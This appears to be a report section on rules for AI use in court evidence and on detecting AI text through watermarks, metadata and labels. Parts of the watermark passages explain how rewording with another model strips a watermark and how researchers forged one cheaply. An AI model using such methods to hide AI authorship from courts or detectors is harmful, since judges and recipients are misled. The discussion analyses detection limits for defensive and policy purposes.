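The Supreme Court of New South Wales' practice note SC Gen 23, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025), took effect on 3 February 2025. Paragraph 10 bans the use of generative AI to produce the content of affidavits, witness statements, character references or other material meant to reflect a witness's evidence. The principle, set out in paragraph 11, is that these documents should reflect "a person's own knowledge, not AI-generated content". Under paragraph 12, a witness who writes her own account may not then use AI to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or otherwise rephrase it. The document must state that AI was not used in any of these ways.

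Paragraph 10 still allows work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting. The note doesn't define that phrase, but elsewhere it permits AI for chronologies, indexes and summaries of documents. A witness in a long building dispute could presumably have a chatbot put 300 emails in date order, then use the list while writing her statement herself. It is less clear whether she could ask the chatbot for a list of questions to answer, since the questions would influence what she remembers to mention.

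Tools that only correct spelling or grammar, transcribe, translate or format don't count as generative AI. *Gen AI practice notes amended following consultation with legal profession* (McCullough Robertson, 2025) reports that the court added translation to this list after consulting lawyers. Chief Justice Andrew Bell defended the ban as a way to prevent inaccuracies and "laziness", and applied it even to law firms' own systems. *'Not a substitute'* (Neilson, 2024) reported that lawyers who broke the ban could face contempt proceedings and have the evidence excluded.

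UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of Australian court rules, lists six other courts and tribunals in the state that have adopted the note. One is the Local Court of New South Wales, whose *Practice Note* (2025) applies it, with any later amendments, to all proceedings there from 12 January 2026. The note may be amended, because Bell invited comments in November 2025 and the UNSW list still showed it as under review in June 2026. Neighbouring Victoria starts from the opposite position, and since May 2026 the Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) has let people use AI to prepare court documents if they comply with its guidance.

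### England's proposed declaration

The Civil Justice Council's interim report of February 2026, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, proposed a rule close to Australia's for witness statements used at trial. The lawyer would declare that AI had not generated the content, "including by way of altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". A claim or written argument would need no declaration if it named the lawyer who took responsibility for it.

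The working group reasoned partly that lawyers may struggle to say when they have used AI as companies build it into ordinary legal software. It also feared that longer declarations would cause more questions and delay, and that naming the tool might seem to shift responsibility to it from the lawyer. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers objected even to the declaration for witness statements. Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements “would reduce efficiency”* reports that the association predicted "satellite litigation", meaning side disputes about the declaration.

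The Civil Justice Council's final report came out at the end of October 2026 with 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. Under its proposals, a witness of fact (someone who describes events, not an expert) would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of the statement. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts “should have to declare AI use” to court* (2026) quotes the working group as saying that the focus is on "the result of such use, not on the use itself".

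This test is more lenient than the Australian one. New South Wales bans AI rephrasing even if the meaning stays the same, while the English declaration seems to allow rewording that doesn't change the substance. The English test is also harder to apply. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concerns that even routine preparation and research could count as influence.

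The interim report proposed that the lawyer make the declaration, but the witness now makes it. A witness whose solicitor drafted the statement may not know what software the solicitor used.

| Document or person | New South Wales, in force | England and Wales, recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Witness statement | No AI-generated or AI-rephrased content, and the statement must say so | Witness declares that AI did not generate or influence the substance |
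| Lawyer's written argument | AI allowed, but the author must confirm that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant, and may not rely only on AI to check them | No declaration, because the lawyer is responsible for it |
| Expert report | Court's permission needed first, then disclosure and normally a record of how the expert used AI, such as the prompts | No permission needed, but the expert declares any AI influence on the substance in enough detail for others to test it |
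| People without lawyers | Same rules as lawyers | CJC and rule committee to consider guidance urgently |

The English recommendations are not yet rules. The committee that writes the civil procedure rules would have to put them into a practice direction.

### "I think he was angry"

Both approaches treat a witness's account differently from a lawyer's argument, with good reason. A judge can look up the cases in a written argument and follow its reasoning, whoever or whatever wrote it, but nobody can look up what a witness saw. Her own words show how sure she is and often what she is relying on. In English civil trials, the written statement usually replaces her opening testimony, so most of the questions she faces come from the other side's lawyer, and the judge may never hear her original wording.

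Suppose a warehouse worker claims that his manager bullied him out of his job. A colleague who was in the room writes, "I think he was angry. He went quiet and put his cup down hard." She asks a chatbot to make this more professional and gets "The manager was visibly angry and behaved in an intimidating manner."

The words "I think" showed the judge that she was inferring the manager's anger, and she gave the silence and the cup as her reasons. A judge who read about them might have decided that the manager was upset, or just tired. The new version keeps her conclusion, removes the evidence for it and adds an accusation of intimidation. She may sign it honestly, because it seems close enough to what she meant.

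If the manager's lawyer asks the witness what she saw, she will say that he went quiet, and she will look as though she exaggerated even though she is honest. If nobody asks, the judge may rely on a word she never chose and find that the manager was intimidating. The trial may also be a year away, and if she prepares by rereading her statement, she could come to remember him as intimidating.

Polishing can weaken evidence too, which is presumably why paragraph 12 mentions diluting. It might turn "He was furious and threw a stapler at the wall" into "He appeared frustrated and acted inappropriately". In Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment, repeated AI rewriting moved both tentative and overconfident texts towards the same moderately confident tone. If that happens to witness statements, a judge can no longer tell which witnesses were certain and which were guessing. Judges also compare witnesses'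 wording for signs of collusion, but three colleagues who all write "visibly angry" may only have used the same chatbot.

Paragraph 12 prohibits the colleague's rewrite. She could not truthfully make the English declaration either, because the rewrite adds intimidation to the substance of her account. If the chatbot had only changed "I think he was angry" to "I believe he was angry", she would still break the Australian rule, but probably not the English one.

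### How a court would find out

Style is a poor guide to whether AI was used, because the signs that exposed the surgeon's report in Darmstadt would be easy to edit out, and a lawyer's drafting can make a statement sound just as stiff. A watermark could help only if the tool had added one and it survived editing. In two recent English criminal cases, which neither set of rules covers, the evidence that mattered was a record of the prompts or the AI's output.

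The first, *R v Gibson*, concerned a victim personal statement (VPS), in which a victim tells the sentencing judge how a crime has affected them. A police officer uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) quotes the officer's prompt, which asked for a statement that would meet the higher harm category for sentencing and be "the most tear-jerking VPS to make a judge or reader weep". Like Autenrieth's request for "0% at fault", the prompt specified the result in advance.

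The Court of Appeal called this "deplorable" in September 2026 and said that no criminal court should ever rely on a statement prepared in this way. The officer lost frontline duties and came under investigation over this and other cases. The offender appealed partly because of the statement, but the court held that it had not increased his sentence. The original judge had recognised the statement as rhetoric and used only a few facts from the interview, such as the balaclava the attacker wore. The judge could do that because the interview existed separately from the statement. If the victim had typed her memories straight into a chatbot and kept no copy, the court would have had nothing to compare the finished text with.

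In the second case, a complainant in a rape trial had used AI to prepare for cross-examination. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026) reports that the complainant's phone contained a summary of their memories and a list of likely questions with suggested answers. The trial judge treated this as coaching and stopped the case. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision, partly because the complainant had given their main account in a recorded police interview long before using AI. The court also noted that witness coaching usually happens in private, whereas the jury in this case could see all of it. It still wanted all witnesses "firmly discouraged" from preparing with AI.

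Most civil witnesses have no recorded interview, and nobody searches their phones. The CJC's interim report acknowledged that AI-prepared statements could mislead unless lawyers have to keep notes or recordings of their interviews. California's police law addresses this problem by requiring departments to keep the first draft. A similar rule for witness statements would let the manager's lawyer compare "I think he was angry" with the version the colleague signed.

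Without such a record, a declaration depends mostly on the honesty of the person making it. It may still stop people who would not otherwise have seen polishing as a problem, and it means that anyone who conceals a rewrite makes a false statement to the court. Dolan and Hill suggest adding a line about AI to the statement of truth that every witness signs. They note that House of Lords committees recently introduced something similar for written evidence.

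### Witnesses without lawyers

The New South Wales note applies to people without lawyers and to employers or neighbours who write character references, but many of them have probably never heard of a practice note. Lawyers must tell experts about the note's requirements, but the note doesn't require them to tell ordinary witnesses. A witness with a lawyer should at least see the required statement about AI when signing.

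If a chatbot has learned that affidavits in New South Wales contain a statement that nobody used AI, it may include that statement when a user asks it for an affidavit. The user would then swear to something false because it seemed to be a required part of the form.

The CJC's working group dealt only with lawyers and experts at first. Its interim report called litigants without lawyers a difficult case because AI may be the only help they can get, and a declaration might alert the judge to possible errors but might also be ignored. The final report still leaves their position unclear, because a litigant who describes what happened to her is also a witness of fact. A court that excludes her statement because a chatbot tidied it may lose the only account of her side. It would often be fairer for the judge to ask her to retell it in her own words.

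### Language, disability and transcription

"Own words" can also be an unfair standard for a witness who has trouble finding words. English practice requires the witness's own words only where practicable. The CJC's interim report treats accessibility software as unobjectionable if it doesn't generate substantive content, while the Australian note doesn't mention such software. Either approach allows speech-to-text for a man who can't type. Software that builds full sentences from the few words a man can manage after a stroke is much closer to generating content, but without it he might not be able to give evidence at all. The Australian note lets a court permit AI in exhibits in exceptional cases, but it has no equivalent provision for the statement itself.

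Even correcting grammar can change evidence. If a witness with limited English writes "He angry me", a tool could correct it to "He was angry with me" or "He made me angry", which mean different things. It would be safer for her to write in her first language. English courts require a foreign-language statement to have a translation with a translator's certificate of accuracy, and anyone who doubts a word can check the original. The CJC's consultation asked whether courts should also accept machine translation if the statement names the tool, so that the other side can check it.

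Both approaches treat transcription as harmless, perhaps too readily. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that social workers' use of such tools is "impacting the integrity of written documents". A tool that records speech word for word preserves a witness's evidence, but one that also tidies or summarises it can do what the chatbot did to the colleague's statement.

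### Lawyers polish statements too

A solicitor could just as easily have written "visibly angry". No English rule requires witnesses to draft their own statements, and lawyers may suggest topics that a witness has left out. In the business courts, a lawyer may take "primary responsibility for drafting" a trial statement as long as its content comes from the record of what the witness said. Some lawyers go much further. Dolan and Hill recount that in *JD Wetherspoon v Harris* (2013), the judge found that parts of a statement were argument presented as evidence and should be struck out.

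So it may seem odd to ban a chatbot from doing what lawyers have done for decades. Lawyers do have professional duties and can lose the right to practise, and a careful one will ask the colleague what she means by "angry" before writing anything down. But lawyers are also paid to help one side win, and their conversations with witnesses are usually confidential, whereas a chatbot may leave a log.

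During the consultation, the CJC's working group recognised that many concerns about AI overlap with older principles about preparing evidence (Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*). That is a reason to apply its final test, whether something influenced the substance, to people as well as to software. The witness could sign a statement of who drafted the text, and the lawyer could keep the witness's first account. The judge could then find any detail in that account that a solicitor or a chatbot had removed.

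## Text watermarks, file metadata and visible labels

Court declarations about AI rely on witnesses' honesty, but software can mark a text or file when creating it, regardless of what the user says later. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that readers cannot see but anyone with the key can test for. Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of which tool made or changed it. A visible label tells the reader that AI wrote or helped to write a text. Labels usually depend on people, because someone has to add them and everyone has to leave them in place.

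### How Claude's watermark works

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The watermark adds no hidden characters and contains no information about the user or the conversation.

In Anthropic's example, a model is completing a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". It might continue with "overcast" or "grey", and a random number normally decides which. The watermark replaces that number with one calculated from a secret key and the few words that came before. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, which introduces a different watermark, compares this to a computer that produces coin tosses from a secret number. The tosses look random, but anyone with the secret number can reproduce them.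 A fair coin would match a given run of 12 tosses only about once in 4,000 tries.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, the SynthID-Text paper, turns this idea into a competition between words:

1. The model works out how likely each word is to come next, as it would without a watermark. (Strictly, models use tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)
2. The key and the preceding words give each candidate word a score. "Grey" can score high in one sentence and low in the next, because different words came before it.
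3. The model draws several candidates according to their usual probabilities, so a likely word may come up more than once.
4. The candidates compete in pairs. The higher score wins, and chance settles a tie. The winners meet in further rounds, with new scores each time, until one word is left.
5. To test a finished text, the detector uses the key to recalculate every word's scores, then averages them. Text from the watermarked model should have an unusually high average.

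The watermarking method selects only from words the model might have chosen anyway, so the text should read the same. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind tested this by giving some Gemini users watermarked answers and found no significant difference in how often they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down.

### Why boilerplate is hard to mark

A simplified version with one round, two candidates and scores of 0 or 1 shows what limits the method. Let c be the chance that both candidates are the same word. If they are, the competition changes nothing and the average score is 0.5. If they differ, the winner scores 0 only when both candidates do, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average is 0.75. Overall:

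mean score = 0.5c + 0.75(1 − c) = 0.5 + 0.25(1 − c)

Unmarked text averages 0.5. Over T words, chance moves that average up or down by about 0.5/√T (one standard deviation). Dividing the watermark's expected effect by this figure gives z, the number of standard deviations by which marked text stands out:

z = 0.25(1 − c) ÷ (0.5/√T) = 0.5(1 − c)√T

An unmarked text would reach a z of 4 about once in 30,000 tests and a z of 0.8 about once in five. The values of c in this table are illustrative.

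| Type of text | c | z for 20 words | z for 400 words | Words needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4 | 400 |
| Boilerplate | 0.92 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10,000 |

If "overcast" and "grey" were equally likely and nothing else was possible, c would be 0.5. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so c is close to 1 and the watermark has no choice of words to influence. *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about a request for Shakespeare's most famous line.

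Legal documents have many passages that leave a model almost no choice of words, such as the standard American declaration under penalty of perjury. A list of the diagnostic criteria for a disorder is similarly constrained. The model has more freedom in the part of an affidavit that describes events and in the "Presentation" section of a psychological assessment. A detector might therefore find a watermark in those parts but not in the formal wording around them.

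Real systems need far less text than the toy model because they use many rounds, which extract more evidence from each word. But more rounds can't help when every candidate is the same word.

OpenAI's test results show the same pattern. Its watermark, textGrain, uses a different method to steer the model's random choices. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words). OpenAI set the detector so that it would wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, which allows less freedom in word choice.

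These figures don't show how well the watermark works in an affidavit or a discharge note. A psychologist's report, with its test scores and stock phrases, differs from general text about psychology. A European Commission (2026) study of marking techniques treats consistent performance across subjects and purposes as a separate requirement. Tests on real types of legal and medical documents, with separate results for the narrative and the boilerplate, would be more useful to a court than one overall detection rate.

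### What happens when someone edits, prints or retypes the text

The watermark is in the sequence of words, so it survives any copying that keeps the words in order. The mother in the custody example could paste the assessment into a word processor, delete the disclaimer, print the rest and post it to the school. If somebody at the school then scanned or retyped it, a detector would still find most of the pattern, though typing errors would weaken it slightly.

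Rewording reduces detection much more. Fan (2026) gives OpenAI's results for 400-token texts in the Chinese-language article *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

The toy model helps explain this steep fall. Suppose each score depends on a word and the four words before it. Replacing a word then spoils its own score and the next four. If someone replaces 10% of the words at random, only about 59% of the scores survive (0.9 to the fifth power), and z falls from 4 to about 2.4. If they replace 25%, about 24% survive and z drops below 1.

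Text watermarks work best for detecting AI use that nobody is trying to hide. Someone who wants to hide it can easily remove the watermark, for example by asking a model without one to reword the text. People can also remove it by accident. A careful lawyer who rewrites a chatbot's draft in her own style may leave too little of the watermark for a detector to find, but it stays intact if a client files the draft unedited.

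Quoting also makes a watermark harder to detect. The most harmful part of the assessment might be a single sentence saying that the findings are consistent with narcissistic personality disorder. In the toy model, 20 words of free prose give a z of only 0.9. If a social worker quotes that sentence in her own report, no test of the report is likely to reveal where it came from. Even a longer extract is diluted by the text around it. In a 1,600-word letter, 400 marked words would give a z of 2, half of what they would give alone. Testing each paragraph separately would avoid the dilution, but shorter passages give a weaker signal, and every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

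When Claude translates a witness's statement, the translation carries Claude's watermark because Claude chose every word, even though the witness supplied all the content. The watermark disappears when a human translates Claude's text into another language.

### What a positive result proves

Anthropic claims only to estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved in writing the text. A positive result does not show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, whether the content is true, who supplied the facts, or whether anyone examined the patient.

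Suppose a psychologist interviews a father for three hours, writes her report in Spanish and has Claude translate it. The translation will probably test positive for a watermark, while an "Assessment" that the mother typed herself, using clinical language she learned online, will test negative. A school that treated the result as a measure of reliability would wrongly trust the mother's document over the psychologist's.

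Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* raises a similar worry about press officers who use Claude only to clean up, translate or format what they wrote. The risk depends on the task. If Claude corrects the punctuation and changes almost no words, it may make too few word choices for a watermark to be detectable. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* infers that a tool that changes only the layout, without regenerating the sentences, would leave no watermark.

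How useful a positive result is to a court depends on the rule the court applies. In New South Wales, a strong watermark in an affidavit would be a good reason to question the witness. But the rules there allow translation tools, and a positive result doesn't show whether someone asked Claude for a translation or a more persuasive version. The result would be less useful under England's proposed test, because the pattern of word choices doesn't show whether AI influenced the substance.

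A positive result from a detector could still justify asking for the chat history. In the Houston case, it could have led the plaintiffs' lawyers to the expert's ChatGPT logs without their having to rely on how one document looked. In *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff expects that watermarks could become evidence in authorship disputes. Li Xiang, first author on OpenAI's technical paper, told Fan that a watermark should serve as a lead and cannot show what share of a text AI wrote.

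Judges would also need to know how often a detector is wrong. Suppose a court tests 1,000 statements of about 400 tokens, of which ChatGPT wrote 50. With 95% detection and 1% false alarms, the court would correctly flag about 48 and wrongly flag about 10, so one in six accusations would be false. If the people who used ChatGPT had each changed a quarter of the words, the court would catch only eight or nine of them, and more than half the accusations would be false. A stricter threshold reduces false accusations. Mistral reports catching 91% to 95% of its watermarked texts of 256 tokens while aiming for one false alarm in 1,000.

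False alarms from a watermark should still be easier to control than those from software that judges style. Products such as Pangram look for phrasing typical of AI, which people can also use. The software engineer Goedecke points out that someone is far more likely to accidentally write like Claude than to accidentally reproduce its watermark.

Watermarks can also be forged deliberately. United Nations University describes work by ETH Zurich researchers who queried a watermarked model enough times to imitate its pattern. They could then put a false watermark on human writing more than 80% of the time, for less than $50. They attacked earlier schemes, so this doesn't show that Claude's is equally vulnerable. A dishonest litigant with no technical skill could instead have Claude reword the other side's genuine letter, then present the result as the letter he received. The real author could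 rebut this by producing the original, if she had kept it.

### Who can run a detector

As of early December 2026, a judge or head teacher can't paste a suspicious document into a public website and test it for every major company's watermark. In November, Stellman (2026) noted in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people had no way to test for Claude's watermark.

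| Company | Which text carries a watermark | Who can test text | Check open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Text from supported Claude models worldwide | Approved organisations, in a private preview | Metadata in files made by Claude |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, with a rollout that began in October; other companies using its models can opt in | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Images and audio |
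| Google | Text from Gemini | Its public detector does not list text | Photos, video and audio |

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives examples of who can apply for its preview, including regulators, law enforcement, the media, independent researchers and educational organisations. The girl's school might therefore get access, but the list doesn't mention courts or the father's lawyer. Anthropic plans to widen access. OpenAI says it keeps its detector off the public web because it could miss watermarks or give false positives. Open access would also help people remove the mark, since they could keep editing a text until the detector no longer found it.

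Google opened its detector to everyone on 7 October, but *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) lists only pictures, video and audio as things the detector checks. According to InfoQ (2026), Google uses its watermark in Gemini and has published a version of the text method for other developers.

Each company has its own key, and may have its own method, so a negative result from Anthropic doesn't rule out that ChatGPT wrote the text. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can usually leave the watermark out. Several of Anthropic's older models may not mark text reliably when a developer changes the settings that control how random the word choices are.

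Soelberg, Dela Torre and the man accused of sending reports about Jane Doe all used ChatGPT in the United States. If someone there did the same today, the text would carry no watermark by default, because OpenAI limits its default watermarking to the EU. Text from Claude would carry one, because Anthropic had no durable way to limit its watermark by region.

### Why signed metadata doesn't follow the text

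Provenance metadata can hold much more information than a watermark. The main standard is C2PA, named after an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A tool that supports it attaches a cryptographically signed record to each file it makes, showing where the file came from and any edits to it. Anyone with the right software can check which company signed the record and whether someone has tampered with it since.

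Claude attaches such a record to supported file types, including PNG and JPEG images. The record is attached to the file, so text copied out of a chat doesn't carry it. When the mother pastes her assessment into a word processor and saves it as a PDF, she creates a new file that never had a record from Anthropic, so she has nothing to remove.

Even images lose their metadata easily. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots among the causes. A lawyer can remove the metadata unintentionally by photographing an exhibit with her phone. OpenAI therefore adds an invisible watermark to its images as well as metadata, because the watermark may survive a screenshot. Its public checker gives no firm conclusion when it finds neither.

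Metadata in a professional's document is most useful for attachments. If a medical report includes a picture of an injury and the file still has a signed record from an image generator, the insurer has strong evidence that AI made or altered the picture. The insurer can conclude almost nothing from a missing record, because most real photographs don't have one either.

### What Article 50 requires

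The companies began marking text because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which separates the duty to mark text for machines from the duty to label it for readers. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to make its text, images, audio and video detectable as artificial. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", so a watermark doesn't have to be impossible to remove.

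The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Axios. By that deadline, Anthropic's list of models with watermarks included models as old as Claude Opus 3.

On 10 June 2026, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that gives more detail on how to comply. Law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the Code is voluntary and has one section for companies that provide AI and another for those who use it to publish. About 190 organisations have signed it, according to Anthropic. The Code exempts text under 200 tokens from watermarking because such text is too short to carry a reliable signal. A note of about 150 words saying that a patient is unfit for work could fall under that limit.

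The duty to add a visible label is much narrower. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, it generally covers AI-generated text only when someone publishes the text to inform the public about matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text, with records to prove it, and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

On that reading, a private letter to a school doesn't need a label, because nobody has published it. A court exhibit normally wouldn't need one either, since a party submits it to persuade a judge. If a campaign group put the same text on its website as a report on the family courts, the duty might apply, unless an editor had properly reviewed it. A court can still demand disclosure under its own rules, as New South Wales does. A few laws, such as the American ones on police reports, also cover particular documents.

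The EU labelling rule therefore leaves out most of the documents that cause trouble in medicine and litigation. There is a reasonable case for this, since a general duty to label private writing would cover millions of harmless emails, and regulators could hardly enforce it without reading people's letters. But the recipient of a private letter is less able than a newspaper's readers to compare reports or wait for a correction, and the father may not even know that the assessment exists.

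### Do people believe a labelled text less?

When AI output takes the form of a clinical or legal document, it matters more whether a label makes readers stop believing the claim than whether it makes them think less of the writer. Many experiments on labels test the second effect.

Disclosing AI use has a fairly consistent effect on the writer's reputation. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 people in Japan read texts such as letters, encyclopaedia entries and policy reports. Participants rated the imaginary author, were told that AI had generated or edited between 0% and 100% of the text, with those sentences highlighted, and then rated the author again. GPT-4o had actually generated all of the texts.

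The larger the share attributed to AI, the less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable the author seemed. Trust fell further for personal letters and emails than for factual descriptions. One participant questioned the sincerity of an apology letter after learning that AI had contributed 10% of it. People who knew more about AI were more tolerant, and overall, participants most often commented that the AI had played an appropriate supporting role. Participants rated the same author twice with only the disclosure in between, so some may have lowered their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it.

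Disclosing AI use also consistently reduced trust in people and organisations in 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, cited in *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's own study, 69 people with a background in machine learning rated summaries of research papers. Those who had to guess whether AI was involved guessed badly but confidently, and their guesses affected how clear and credible they found the text. Yet the summaries rated best were written by a person and edited by a model. Suspicion of AI can therefore lower readers' opinion of a text even when AI has improved it.

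Without a label, readers may not adjust for AI at all. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026), 214 people rated unlabelled posts written by a person or reworked by a model. Reworking made no detectable difference to trust on average, and people identified it only 49% of the time. One prompt asked the model to add an idea that wasn't in the original, and readers rated the resulting posts as more trustworthy. That is worrying for a letter about a real person, because a detail the model added could make the whole letter more convincing.

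Labels have done less to change what people believe. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The arguments moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change that shift, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it, although most participants believed the label they saw.

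That label may have been unusually flattering, because "expert" suggests competence. People can also weigh a policy argument for themselves, but they can't judge from a report whether a stranger has a personality disorder. Joos and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Li and Yang used a more neutral label, "AI-generated", on both real AI misinformation and human writing. They found that it had no significant effect on perceived accuracy or credibility. Naming the AI as the source also didn't reduce people's confidence in its legal advice in the earlier experiment by Schneiders and colleagues.

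The evidence is mixed on whether an AI label lowers readers' opinion of a text. Akpinar and colleagues cite work by Zhu and others in which identical texts received far better ratings with the label "Human" than with "AI". They also cite a study by Rae that separates judgements of the text from judgements of its writer. Readers trusted the quality of the text equally with or without the label, but considered writers labelled as using AI less qualified and less hard-working.

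A label on the custody assessment could fail in the same way. A teacher might think less of the mother for using a chatbot and still worry about letting the girl leave with her father. "AI-generated" identifies the tool, but the teacher most needs to know what the claims are based on. A better notice would be "A chatbot wrote this from the mother's account. Nobody has examined the father." The experiments above did not test notices like this.

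A label that denies AI use can also add unearned credibility. When Nakano and colleagues told participants that AI had written 0% of a text, many praised the author's skill and sincerity. The statement denying AI use that New South Wales requires in affidavits might have the same effect on a judge or an opponent, whether or not it is true.

### Checking the person instead of the text

A recipient could also ask for proof that a qualified person did the work, instead of asking whether AI wrote the document. For example, the school could accept a psychological assessment only if a named psychologist on the professional register has signed it. It would then reject the mother's PDF immediately because there is no name on it. It would also reject the PDF if she had typed every word herself, a case that no watermark or AI label could catch.

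Looking up the name won't expose a forgery that uses a real psychologist's details. Although it takes longer than running a detector, the school should find her contact details independently of the document and ask her whether the file is hers and whether she examined the father.

A digital signature could do part of this automatically. The professional body would link a signing key to the psychologist's registration, and software would show whether she had signed that exact file and whether anyone had changed it since. The cryptography is similar to that behind C2PA records. Copying the text into a new file would remove the signature too, but the school wouldn't accept an assessment without one, whereas losing an AI mark makes a text look more like human work.

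Digital signatures help only if recipients insist on them, and at present many would accept a convincing PDF without one. Requiring signatures would also burden some honest people. Some patients can't afford a new appointment to get an old letter signed again, and small clinics would need to manage their signing keys securely.

A valid signature doesn't show how the signer reached an opinion. To catch cases like those of 3M's expert and the surgeon in Darmstadt, the signature would have to cover specific statements about the work, such as the date of the examination, the records the expert read and how the expert used AI. A lawyer could check those statements, and false ones would be easier to punish.

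A school also should not ignore a message just because no professional signed it. If a mother writes that her daughter came home from a visit with bruises, staff should act on the warning whether she wrote it alone or with a chatbot. They can take it seriously as a mother's report of what she saw without treating it as a psychologist's finding about the father.

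## Should a model refuse, warn or write the document differently?

A school that requires a psychologist's signature stops a false assessment when it is submitted. The company behind the chatbot could act earlier, by changing what the model writes when someone asks for the document.

Suppose the mother in the custody dispute goes back to the chatbot and pastes in twelve text messages from her former husband. She says the family court will hear the case in three weeks and asks for a psychological assessment of him to give the judge. Three of the messages are "Can't do Saturday. Work.", "You always do this" and "I'm not discussing it."

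### What twelve messages leave out

Nobody has examined him, and the messages don't show how he behaves with his daughter or what he was replying to. "You always do this" might be contempt or a fair complaint from a man whose visit she had just moved for the third time.

She also chose the messages. If he sent her 1,500 in a year and one in a hundred was curt or hostile, she had 15 to pick from. Many people going through a bitter separation have probably sent 15 like that. She could choose an unrepresentative dozen without being dishonest, because people remember and screenshot the worst messages.

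The chatbot also didn't use an assessment instrument, so no tested scoring rule connects the messages to a diagnosis, and no qualified person is responsible for the result. If the father's lawyer asks how "Work" became "limited empathy", the mother can't explain it, and the lawyer can't cross-examine the chatbot.

### Five answers to the same request

| Response | Use to the mother | After copying | How she could undo it |
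|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Little, unless it explains why | Nothing to copy | Reword the request or try another chatbot |
| Write the assessment, with a disclaimer in the chat | Looks like what she wanted, but may backfire in court | Disclaimer usually lost | Copy only the assessment |
| State the limits inside the assessment | Much the same, with less risk of misleading the judge | Limits stay unless someone quotes only the conclusion | Delete a few lines |
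| Leave blanks for a qualified person | Little for her, a lot for a psychologist | Blanks stay | Delete them or fill them in falsely |
| Write a dated chronology instead | High | Dates and sources stay with each entry | Have another chatbot turn it into an assessment |

A refusal is honest, since nobody could assess the father from this material. But if the model says only "I can't help with that", she still has the twelve messages and a hearing coming up. She might then ask for "a profile of his communication style" and get most of the assessment under another title.

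Writing the document as requested and putting a disclaimer outside it is the worst of the five options. The user sees the warning but already knows where the text came from, while the judge, who doesn't know, never sees it.

Stating the limits inside the document is better. The assessment could open with "Examination: none. Tests: none. Source: twelve messages selected by the mother. Father's account: not sought." A judge who reads those lines will give the rest little weight, but they are easy to miss if the judge turns straight to the conclusion. The conclusion must therefore also state that "these messages do not show whether Mr D. has a personality disorder," which leaves little of the assessment.

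Psychologists who review records without meeting the person have to disclose that in their reports, so "Examination: none" could make a chatbot's text look more like the work of a scrupulous professional. The source line is a better warning, because a psychologist would be unlikely to base an opinion on twelve messages that one parent picked.

A psychologist who has interviewed the father can fill in blanks for "Date of interview", "Tests given" and "Opinion" from her notes, but the mother can't do so truthfully. Most people would see that inventing an interview date is forgery, not tidying up. Someone in a hurry can still delete the blanks, as with the placeholders in AI-drafted police reports. The model must also leave the opinion blank. If it writes the opinion and omits only the signature, the mother has a finished conclusion and a reason to look for somebody to sign it.

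The chronology leaves out the assessment altogether. A typical entry would be "3 March, 18:12. He wrote: 'Can't do Saturday. Work.' The mother says this cancelled a visit due the next morning." If a social worker quotes that entry in her own report, the date and the source go with it. The format implies only that someone put messages in order, which is true. The New South Wales practice note also allows AI to do this task for a court case.

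A chronology may help her case more than a diagnosis would. A judge deciding where a girl should live needs to know whether her father turns up for visits, and four cancelled visits in March are evidence about that. If one of the messages is a threat, such as "I know where you park", the judge should read its exact words, because they are far more alarming than "displays controlling behaviour".

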